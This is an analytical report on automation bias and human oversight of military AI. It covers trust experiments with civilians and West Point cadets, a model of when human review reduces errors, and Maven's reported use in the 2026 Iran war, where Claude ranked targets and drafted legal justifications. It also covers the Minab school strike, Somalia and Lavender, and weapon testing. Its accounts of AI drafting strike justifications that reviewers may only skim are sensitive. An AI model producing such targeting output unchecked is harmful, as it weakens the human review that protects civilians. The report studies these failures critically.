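Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could keep or change their answer. The researchers told them that the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers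 randomised whether the suggestion was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people come closest to the right level of trust.

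The curve doesn't show this, because it counts every switch, including those that corrected a mistake. A 25% switching rate could therefore be too high, too low or about right. A chart in the paper's appendix separates the switches that corrected an error from those that introduced one. Among people who had done poorly in practice and had the least background in AI, switches introduced errors about as often as they corrected them. The share that corrected an error rose to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

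The top of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on both questions about how AI works. The study compared different people instead of teaching anyone, so it can't show that a short course on AI would push novices up the curve into overconfidence, though anyone designing such a course should check for this.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right later switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This is roughly how calibrated trust would look, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help.

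### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to work out the right answer.

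| | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. If half the trials had wrong advice, as the design implies, civilians followed it in 143 of about 796 cases, or 18%, and cadets in 20 of about 258, or 8%. These figures nearly match the bottom row, which comes from a statistical model of 870 wrong-advice trials, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes toward AI, and AI background. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3% for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1% for cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

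The same correction makes the figures for right advice look strange. If the advice was right in about 796 of the civilian trials, 718 rejections would mean that civilians rejected right advice 90% of the time, and cadets would have rejected it 89% of the time. The way the researchers counted is a more likely explanation. They counted a person as having "followed" the AI only if that person switched to its answer, so someone who answered "enemy", saw the AI agree and kept that answer may have been recorded as rejecting right advice.

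Kahn and colleagues say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which would rule this out. But their totals are close to the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice. For civilians, 702 people times five easier rounds, with AI advice in 45% of them, gives about 1,580. The 45% therefore probably doesn't measure algorithm aversion, and the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is doubtful. Counting only the trials in which a person was wrong and the AI disagreed would settle the matter.

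The evidence that cadets and civilians differed in following wrong advice is stronger, but the cause of the difference is less clear. In the five practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their first answer to the advice of an apparently tested system, so some of the civilians' switching may have been sensible. The gap remained when the model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

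Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The statistical model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study. The researchers surveyed civilians from nine countries in 2022, before chatbots became commonplace, and cadets at an American academy three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks.

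The test also did not cover the other half of automation bias, which is missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. In the rounds without advice, participants had no chance to revise their answers. Studying that failure would require something like a screen of aircraft on which the software fails to flag one. The cadets also had nothing at stake if they answered the 12-minute survey wrong, and experienced officers or enlisted operators might behave differently.

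### When a human check reduces errors

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a person reviews every answer. The reviewer catches 80% of the system's errors but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers:

- Of the 5 wrong answers, the reviewer corrects 4 and leaves 1.
- Of the 95 right answers, the reviewer changes 4.75 to wrong ones.

The total is 5.75 errors, compared with 5 for the system alone. A reviewer who sounds impressive has made the results slightly worse, because there are many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

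Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and $o$ the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is

$$(1-a)(1-c) + a\,o$$

This is lower than the system's own error rate, $1-a$, only if the reviewer fixes more than they spoil:

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,o \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c}{o} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When the machine is 95% accurate, its correct answers outnumber its errors by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 to 1. A reviewer therefore improves accuracy only if the share of errors caught is more than 19 times the share of correct answers overturned. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors must overturn less than about 4.2% of the correct answers. One who overturns 5% would have to catch more than 95% of the errors.

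| System's accuracy | Errors caught must exceed correct answers overturned by a factor of |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

As systems improve, the required ratio rises steeply and people may get worse at the job. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct alerts in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

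The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but their costs differ, just as they do when a commander sets a detector's threshold. Suppose every answer is a recommendation to attack, and the reviewer can only approve or cancel. If wrongly approving an attack is $k$ times as bad as wrongly cancelling one, review reduces the total harm when

$$k\,c > \frac{a}{1-a}\,o$$

With the reviewer above, this requires $k$ to be greater than about 1.2. So the review raises the number of errors but is still worth having if a wrongful attack is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed one. When the targets are incoming missiles, the review can do more harm than good, because wrongly cancelling a shot may lead to many deaths on the ground.

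The reviewer doesn't have to check every answer. Suppose the system's confidence scores are good enough to pick out 20 of the 100 answers that contain 4 of the 5 errors. Accuracy among those 20 is only 80%, so the required ratio is 4, well below the reviewer's ratio of 16. Checking only those answers corrects 3.2 errors and introduces 0.8, which reduces the total from 5 to 2.6. The reviewer also has five times as long for each answer. This works only if the scores are low where the system is likely to be wrong. A decoy built to look exactly like a launcher would get a high score, so the reviewer would never see it.

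A reviewer also needs some information that the system lacks or has ignored. The operators who shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and the icon on their screen and the lack of an IFF reply both suggested a hostile target. Another minute at the same screen might have helped, but only because the Tornado was about to turn, which would have given them new evidence. On the Vincennes, the consoles already showed contrary evidence, so a glance at the aircraft's altitude would have been a real check.

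### Evidence for the remedies

Training is the most common recommendation, and the cases show that its content matters more than its amount. The RAF inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their exercises had focused on recognising generic threats and spent too little time on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. More training of the same kind would have made crews quicker to trust the computer. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that some of the officers' skills in following other air traffic had deteriorated during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

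A better exercise would include planted errors at a realistic rate. Trainers should count both the errors operators catch and the correct answers they overturn. The West Point results are encouraging about educated young officers in general, but they don't show what to teach, because no one compared cadets who took a particular course with cadets who didn't.

Some evidence also supports telling operators how reliable a system is. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was still undergoing testing (4.6%). The comparable civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates are about half those in the paper's summary table, and the paper doesn't explain why, but the contrast between the groups is clear. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

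The researchers randomised whether the advice was right separately from how the adviser was described, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to a label that carried no information about accuracy, though they had no way of knowing this, and outside the experiment it is sensible to pay attention to test results. But the result shows only that a claim of testing changes behaviour. The claim would have the same effect if the manufacturer had exaggerated it, or if the tests took place in a desert and the operator was in the snow. A calibrated score for each answer would be more useful than a general assurance, for the reason given above, though neither experiment tested one.

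Explanations help less than one might expect. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, "Hostile: fast, descending, no IFF reply" would have been an accurate explanation of the Patriot computer's reasoning, and every item in it would have made the crew more confident. An explanation helps when it gives the operator something to check, such as "no IFF reply; second code not loaded".

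The same review found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. One obvious way to do this is to ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the machine's. This keeps the machine's answer from shaping what the person looks for, and it records what the person thought beforehand. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, and civilians still followed wrong advice in about 18% of the trials where they received it. No group saw the advice first, so these studies can't show whether answering first lowered that figure.

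Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn, which would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. It takes time too, so it could suit an analyst who has an hour to identify a building but would be much harder for a Patriot crew with one minute and several tracks.

Confirmation from other people is a useful check only if they reached their view independently. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report of a descending aircraft, but investigators couldn't establish that any of them had reached that view separately. Four people on one radio circuit can easily all be relying on the same observation. After the shootdown, both Fogarty and Crowe recommended showing altitude on the large displays, which would have let everyone check the report without leaving their work. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with software,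 displays and training to support it, and better links to other air defence systems. The links seem the most valuable of these proposals because they would give operators grounds for disagreeing with the computer, whereas more authority without more information would mostly give them more chances to guess.

### Machines that share a medic's priorities

All these remedies depend on someone eventually being able to tell whether the advice was right, which is often impossible in battlefield triage. When two soldiers are badly wounded and there is only one surgical team, experienced medics may disagree about whether to treat the one in greatest danger or the one most likely to survive, and neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

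DARPA has worked with Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, on In the Moment, a programme that tests whether people delegate such decisions more readily to an AI that shares their priorities. Under the plan DARPA announced in 2022, researchers measure the priorities behind a medic's choices and adjust an algorithm to match. Medics then review sets of decisions without knowing whether each set came from a person, a matched algorithm or an unmatched one, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding the source usefully separates the medics' opinions of the decisions from their opinions of AI.

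Willingness to delegate is different from calibrated trust. A medic may prefer the matched algorithm because it makes the choices the medic would make, including the bad ones. If both tend to underestimate internal bleeding, the medic will find the algorithm's decisions reasonable and catch few of its errors. A trial could test for this by including some cases that have a right answer, such as a patient whose falling blood pressure both are likely to overlook, and comparing how often medics reject wrong decisions from matched and unmatched algorithms.

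## The Maven Smart System and AI targeting in war

The Maven Smart System combines detectors, mapping software, weapon-matching tools and a language model in one platform, which US commands use to choose and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to help analysts review drone footage. Google worked on the early software but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir built the current platform. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the Pentagon made the system a program of record in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

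### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse, and the truck might be carrying a missile launcher. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) lists Maven's main functions as merging sensor feeds, classifying targets, recommending weapons and assembling strike packages. The truck would go through roughly these steps, though the details vary between units:

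| Step | Software | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor feed | Brings in the drone's video; no model has to interpret it yet | Decides where to point the camera |
| Detection | A vision model draws a box around the truck and labels it | Looks at the box and the picture |
| Fused map | Data-matching software links the box to radar tracks, radio intercepts and older reports | Checks that they all concern the same truck |
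| Candidate target | A language model can summarise the reports and rank the truck against other candidates | Nominates the truck or drops it |
| Review | Displays the file | Analysts check the identification, lawyers check the legality, and a commander approves or rejects the strike |
| Pairing with a weapon | Planning software compares the available aircraft and missiles | Chooses one |
| Assessment | A vision model can compare images from before and after the strike | Judges what the strike hit and whether to strike again |

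The fused map can make identification much more accurate. In the earlier launcher example, the looser threshold gave 90 true alerts and 99 false ones. Suppose that intercepts place a military radio near 80% of the detected launchers and near 4% of the objects behind the false alerts. If analysts keep only the alerts with a radio nearby, 72 true alerts and about 4 false ones remain, and precision rises from 48% to 95%. However, the analysts also discard 18 launchers that the detector had found. The gain also depends on the two sources having different errors. If 40 of the 99 false alerts are fuel trucks that carry the same radios, precision reaches only 64%.

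The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs. A commander reviewing a target may have no quick way to find out which inputs its identification is based on, or how old they are.

Many targets skip the first two steps. Bases and headquarters don't move, so intelligence staff put them on lists years in advance, and Maven receives their locations from a database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. For a building on a list, the main risk is an outdated entry, so the detector's accuracy hardly matters.

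### Claude's role

Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Accounts of what it did differ. Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* describes a natural-language interface, which lets an operator type a question instead of building a search. According to Military Times, Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets attacked using intelligence that Claude gathered.

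The larger claims about Claude's role probably confuse its work with Maven's. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Military Times credits Maven as a whole with generating hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. If Claude ranked a list of existing targets, a reporter could easily write that it had suggested them. Ranking still influences decisions because staff who are short of time start at the top of the list.

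The legal drafts are more worrying. Before an attack, someone has to establish that the target is a military objective and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A language model can write a fluent paragraph on both from the target's file. But if the file wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, the paragraph will justify bombing the school. Lawyers who write the justification themselves have to look for the facts, so they are more likely to notice that some are missing than lawyers who edit a finished draft. It is unclear how closely lawyers checked Claude's drafts.

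The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war despite its break with Anthropic. Taken at face value, its November statement about "war activities" means that Claude is no longer used for targeting. It is unclear which model now ranks targets in Maven and whether the change altered the rankings.

### Staff numbers and time for review

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In a 2024 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven performed about as well as the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues repeat the comparison and write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. They may have restated the staffing figure as a time saving, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

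Maven probably saves a great deal of work, but the comparison is too loose to show how much. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war with the networks and software of its day. Better communications alone would have replaced some of those 2,000 people. The two counts also may not cover the same jobs, such as maintaining the software or gathering the intelligence beforehand.

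US forces used Maven much more heavily in the Iran war. According to the official count Terrill gives in Military Times, they found and struck over 2,000 separate targets with its help in the first 96 hours. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours of staff time in past conflicts.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about 21 an hour. If each review takes $t$ hours and targets arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the number of people reviewing at any moment is

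$$N = \lambda t = \frac{2000}{96} \times 0.5 \approx 10.4$$

for a review of half an hour. Working in three shifts, that takes just over 30 people, which a large headquarters could easily provide. The first day was twice as busy and would have needed about 21 reviewers at a time. If reviewers reject one candidate for every one they approve, the requirement doubles again. A cell of 20 people, like the one in the CSET comparison, would have about seven on duty per shift. They could give each target 19 minutes on average, or less than 10 on the first day, provided they did nothing else.

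So the pace alone doesn't prove that people skipped their checks, especially since they could do much of the checking before the war. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally look over preselected targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, how long they spent or what they looked at. It would be especially useful to know how many candidates they rejected. If they rejected only one in a thousand, either the list had extraordinarily few errors or the reviewers were approving almost anything they were shown.

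Maven has spread well beyond the units that first used it. NATO bought a version for its operational command in March 2025. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened the system to every US Marine Corps command, including the reserves, on any suitable network. The previous licence covered only certain units on one secret network. According to Terrill, some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August, and the Corps now files its situation reports through it. Many of these Marines may never handle a target, so the figure measures Maven's convenience better than its value in combat.

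### The Minab school strike

The US target whose handling the public knows most about is the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, which should not have been on the target list. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts are higher. By early March, an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The full investigation has been under way since March, and its findings are known only through officials who spoke anonymously, mainly to Bloomberg.

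The error started in the target data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had new entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst used a digital tool to note the changes, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the entry. According to The Decoder, the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

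Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls and playground markings had been there for a year or more. If those dates are right, a careful look at the old pictures could have raised doubts, and so could a search for the school's website.

AI became involved when staff loaded the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that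 no evidence shows its software was at fault. Palantir may be describing its contract correctly, but if staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, they showed a kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

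The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed humans, not AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds the department responsible, and points out that a US strike killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015. They are right about where the false entry came from, and an older targeting process that used the same database could have led to a strike on the same school. Maven may still have contributed, because some staff thought it had checked the entry and because it left less time for someone to ask questions. Anonymous summaries of an unpublished report are not enough to determine how much either effect mattered.

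Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible job for software because a false alarm leads only to a second look. But staff may come to rely on the warnings and look less closely at targets without one. Planting outdated entries in the intelligence would test whether this happens.

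In September, UN investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon says only that the incident remains under investigation. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report on the strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times.

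Even less is publicly known about a later strike, on 1 September, when US weapons hit a wedding in the port town of Kuhestak and killed five civilians. The US said it had aimed at a nearby communications tower. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign of a continuing inquiry three months later, so there are no findings about the target data or any use of AI.

### Somalia before and after Maven

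A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept looked for an answer in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's vision models in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the last row follows:

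| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but the evidence that strikes became more harmful is statistically weak. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying share had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

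Other changes in US policy could explain both parts. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

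The dates make the comparison harder to interpret, because roughly nine of the 24 "before" months came after the rule change. Monthly counts would show whether strikes began to rise in the spring of 2017 or only once Maven arrived. It would still be hard to isolate Maven's effect without knowing which strikes used it. With that information, researchers could compare similar strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and according to the investigation, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

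The investigation's headline is therefore accurate about timing but doesn't address cause. Its narrower conclusion is sounder: these records contain no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduces harm. The records don't rule out a benefit either, since looser rules could have hidden one. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

Early Maven models were unreliable. The Intercept, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, so it should have been one of the easier places for them.

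Official casualty counts can't be used to measure Maven's effect. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. In internal documents for the first half of 2019, the command tracked seven reports alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded, but it had not accepted any of them, according to The Intercept (2020). Some of the allegations may have been false, but the official count is too close to zero to show whether civilian casualties rose or fell.

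### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson, Maven's vision model detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

The vehicle was about 300 metres from the raid. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

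Maven did well as a detector in Barisha because it found a real vehicle that people had overlooked. But a box around a vehicle doesn't show who is inside or where they are going. The commander had to judge that during a raid, when the vehicle could have been bringing fighters. If Barakat's account is right, three farm workers might have been spared if the detector had missed the vehicle. Better recall can increase civilian deaths when the people receiving the alerts have no time to investigate them.

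Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. A US official had first linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said it had helped identify targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That admission doesn't establish whether Maven had flagged the place where al-Rawi died.

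### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender to pick out people as suspected militants. Much of the public account of Lavender comes from +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for a report in April 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked had been marked in error.

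A single officer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Checking for a male voice or name would catch a woman using a militant's old phone, but not a man who shares a militant's name. If most of the people wrongly marked were men, the check would have missed most of the errors.

According to +972, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred names. The main problem is that the officers checked whether each person had ties to Hamas, which is a looser test than whether the law allowed an attack on that person. The share of unlawful targets could therefore have been well above 10%. The sample size is a smaller problem, since a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about three percentage points.

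The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this disagreement is about wording, because a database can also hold a score for every person in it. How long and how well analysts reviewed targets is a factual question, but the military has released no records that would answer it.

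Citing a Washington Post report from later in 2024, Kahn and colleagues write that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Consistent with this, Fortune (2024) had concluded from the +972 report itself that people decide how much oversight to apply and how many civilian deaths to accept.

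Short reviews and permissive thresholds could both have occurred, but they need different remedies. Training might help an analyst who defers too readily to a score, but it would do little if commanders had set the threshold so low that an analyst who followed every rule would still approve the wrong people as targets.

An average error rate can also hide the effect of lowering a threshold. In an invented example, a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, and 5% of them are errors. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the threshold until the list reaches 37,000 people, 10% of them errors. The number of errors rises from 1,000 to 3,700. The 17,000 added names therefore include 2,700 errors, a rate of about 16%. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know this rate, because it applies to the people the decision would add to the list.

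## Testing systems and setting rules for their use

To test a system, testers need a written description of the conditions in which it has to do its job. They can then check, for example, whether software distinguishes hostile drones from friendly ones at up to two kilometres, by flying both kinds past it and counting the mistakes. A requirement that a system "works in combat" is untestable because it doesn't specify what counts as a failure.

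### The operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. For the imaginary depot system, which labels approaching drones and proposes launching an interceptor, the envelope might look like this:

| Condition | Limits |
| --- | --- |
| Objects | Birds, the army's own drones and hostile drones of listed types |
| Distance | 300 metres to 2 kilometres |
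| Weather | Day or night, but no fog or heavy snow |
| Numbers | Up to four objects at once |
| Operator | Trained on this system, with at least 15 seconds per decision |

The table should include the operator's limits, because someone who copes well with four objects may approve everything when there are twelve. Crews can also use each limit as an instruction. For example, detectors often lose accuracy in new conditions, so a crew in fog should stop relying on the detector's labels.

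Testers then sample cases from the envelope. If 10% of drones arrive at night, a sample of 300 cases in the same proportions will include only about 30 at night. If the system handles all 30 without failing, testers can conclude only that its failure rate at night is below about 9.5%. They should therefore run extra night cases, then weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

An enemy will look for the conditions in which the system is weakest rather than pick cases at random. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, therefore requires tests against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A team that tries to fool the system can find weaknesses that random sampling would miss, but the team's success rate doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

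### What 300 clean trials show

The buyer should set acceptable error rates before the test, with separate limits for missing a hostile drone and for labelling a friendly one hostile. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. It doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive gives no number for "acceptable", so someone has to choose one for each weapon.

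Suppose the depot's buyer accepts a 1% chance that the system will label a friendly drone hostile. Testers fly friendly drones past it in 300 independent trials and see no failures. The test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, using the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of clean cases. A depot with 50 friendly flights a day could still average one wrong label every two days.

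The trials also have to be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 images, but if they all show one drone against one patch of sky, they are closer to one trial than to 300.

Allowing no failures in 300 trials is hard on good systems. A longer test that tolerates a few failures gives the same protection against a system with a 1% failure rate and rejects fewer of the better ones:

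| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 1,050 trials, up to 5 failures allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |

The longer test requires more than three times as many flights. An army using the shorter one may be tempted to repeat a failed test until the system passes, which would make the 95% figure meaningless.

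### Testing the operator with the system

Testing the software and the operator separately can give a misleading combined error rate. Suppose the software labels 2% of friendly drones hostile, and operators in a classroom catch 80% of wrong labels. Together, these results suggest that only 0.4% of friendly drones would be labeled hostile without the operator noticing. But in the classroom, operators had a minute per label and saw errors that the trainers had chosen. At the console, they have 15 seconds, and the drones that the software mislabels may also look hostile to them on camera. If operators catch only 30% of those errors, the combined rate is 1.4%, which is above the buyer's limit.

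A joint test would reveal this, but it needs many trials. At a 2% error rate, 300 trials contain only about six wrong labels, too few to measure how many the operators catch. Testers can plant extra errors, but operators who find one label in five wrong will check more carefully than they would on a normal shift. The experiments on trust suggest that people tend to check consistently accurate systems less. Spreading planted errors over weeks of routine training would be slower but more realistic.

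For weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires officials to verify before fielding that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgment. It doesn't specify a measure, but testers could count how many planted errors operators catch and how many correct answers they overturn, as recommended for training.

### Drift and retraining

A system's accuracy can fall when conditions change, for example when the enemy buys a new drone or the trees lose their leaves. Engineers call this decline drift. It can go unnoticed because nobody routinely checks the system's outputs against the right answers once it is in use.

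The depot's unit could watch for it by having analysts label a random sample of 200 recordings each month. If the system mislabelled 2% of all objects when it entered service, they would expect about four errors. At that rate, ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred, so the army could agree beforehand to investigate whenever a sample contains at least ten. If the error rate rose to 6%, about three monthly samples in four would reach that threshold. A rise to 3% would usually go undetected in a single month's sample, so detecting it would require larger samples or totals over several months.

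Developers usually correct drift by retraining the model, but the 300 clean trials tested only the old version, and a retrained model can lose abilities that the old one had. Suppose engineers run both versions on the same 3,000 cases, and the new one fixes 40 errors and introduces 12. The new version is better on average, but if all 12 new errors involve the same type of friendly drone, the unit that flies it is worse off. Rerunning old cases is a good way to catch such losses, although developers who have tuned a model on those cases also need fresh ones.

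Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes to a weapon's software, to ensure that critical safety features still work. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram AI quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those reviewed. The directive leaves officials to decide how much retraining counts as substantial.

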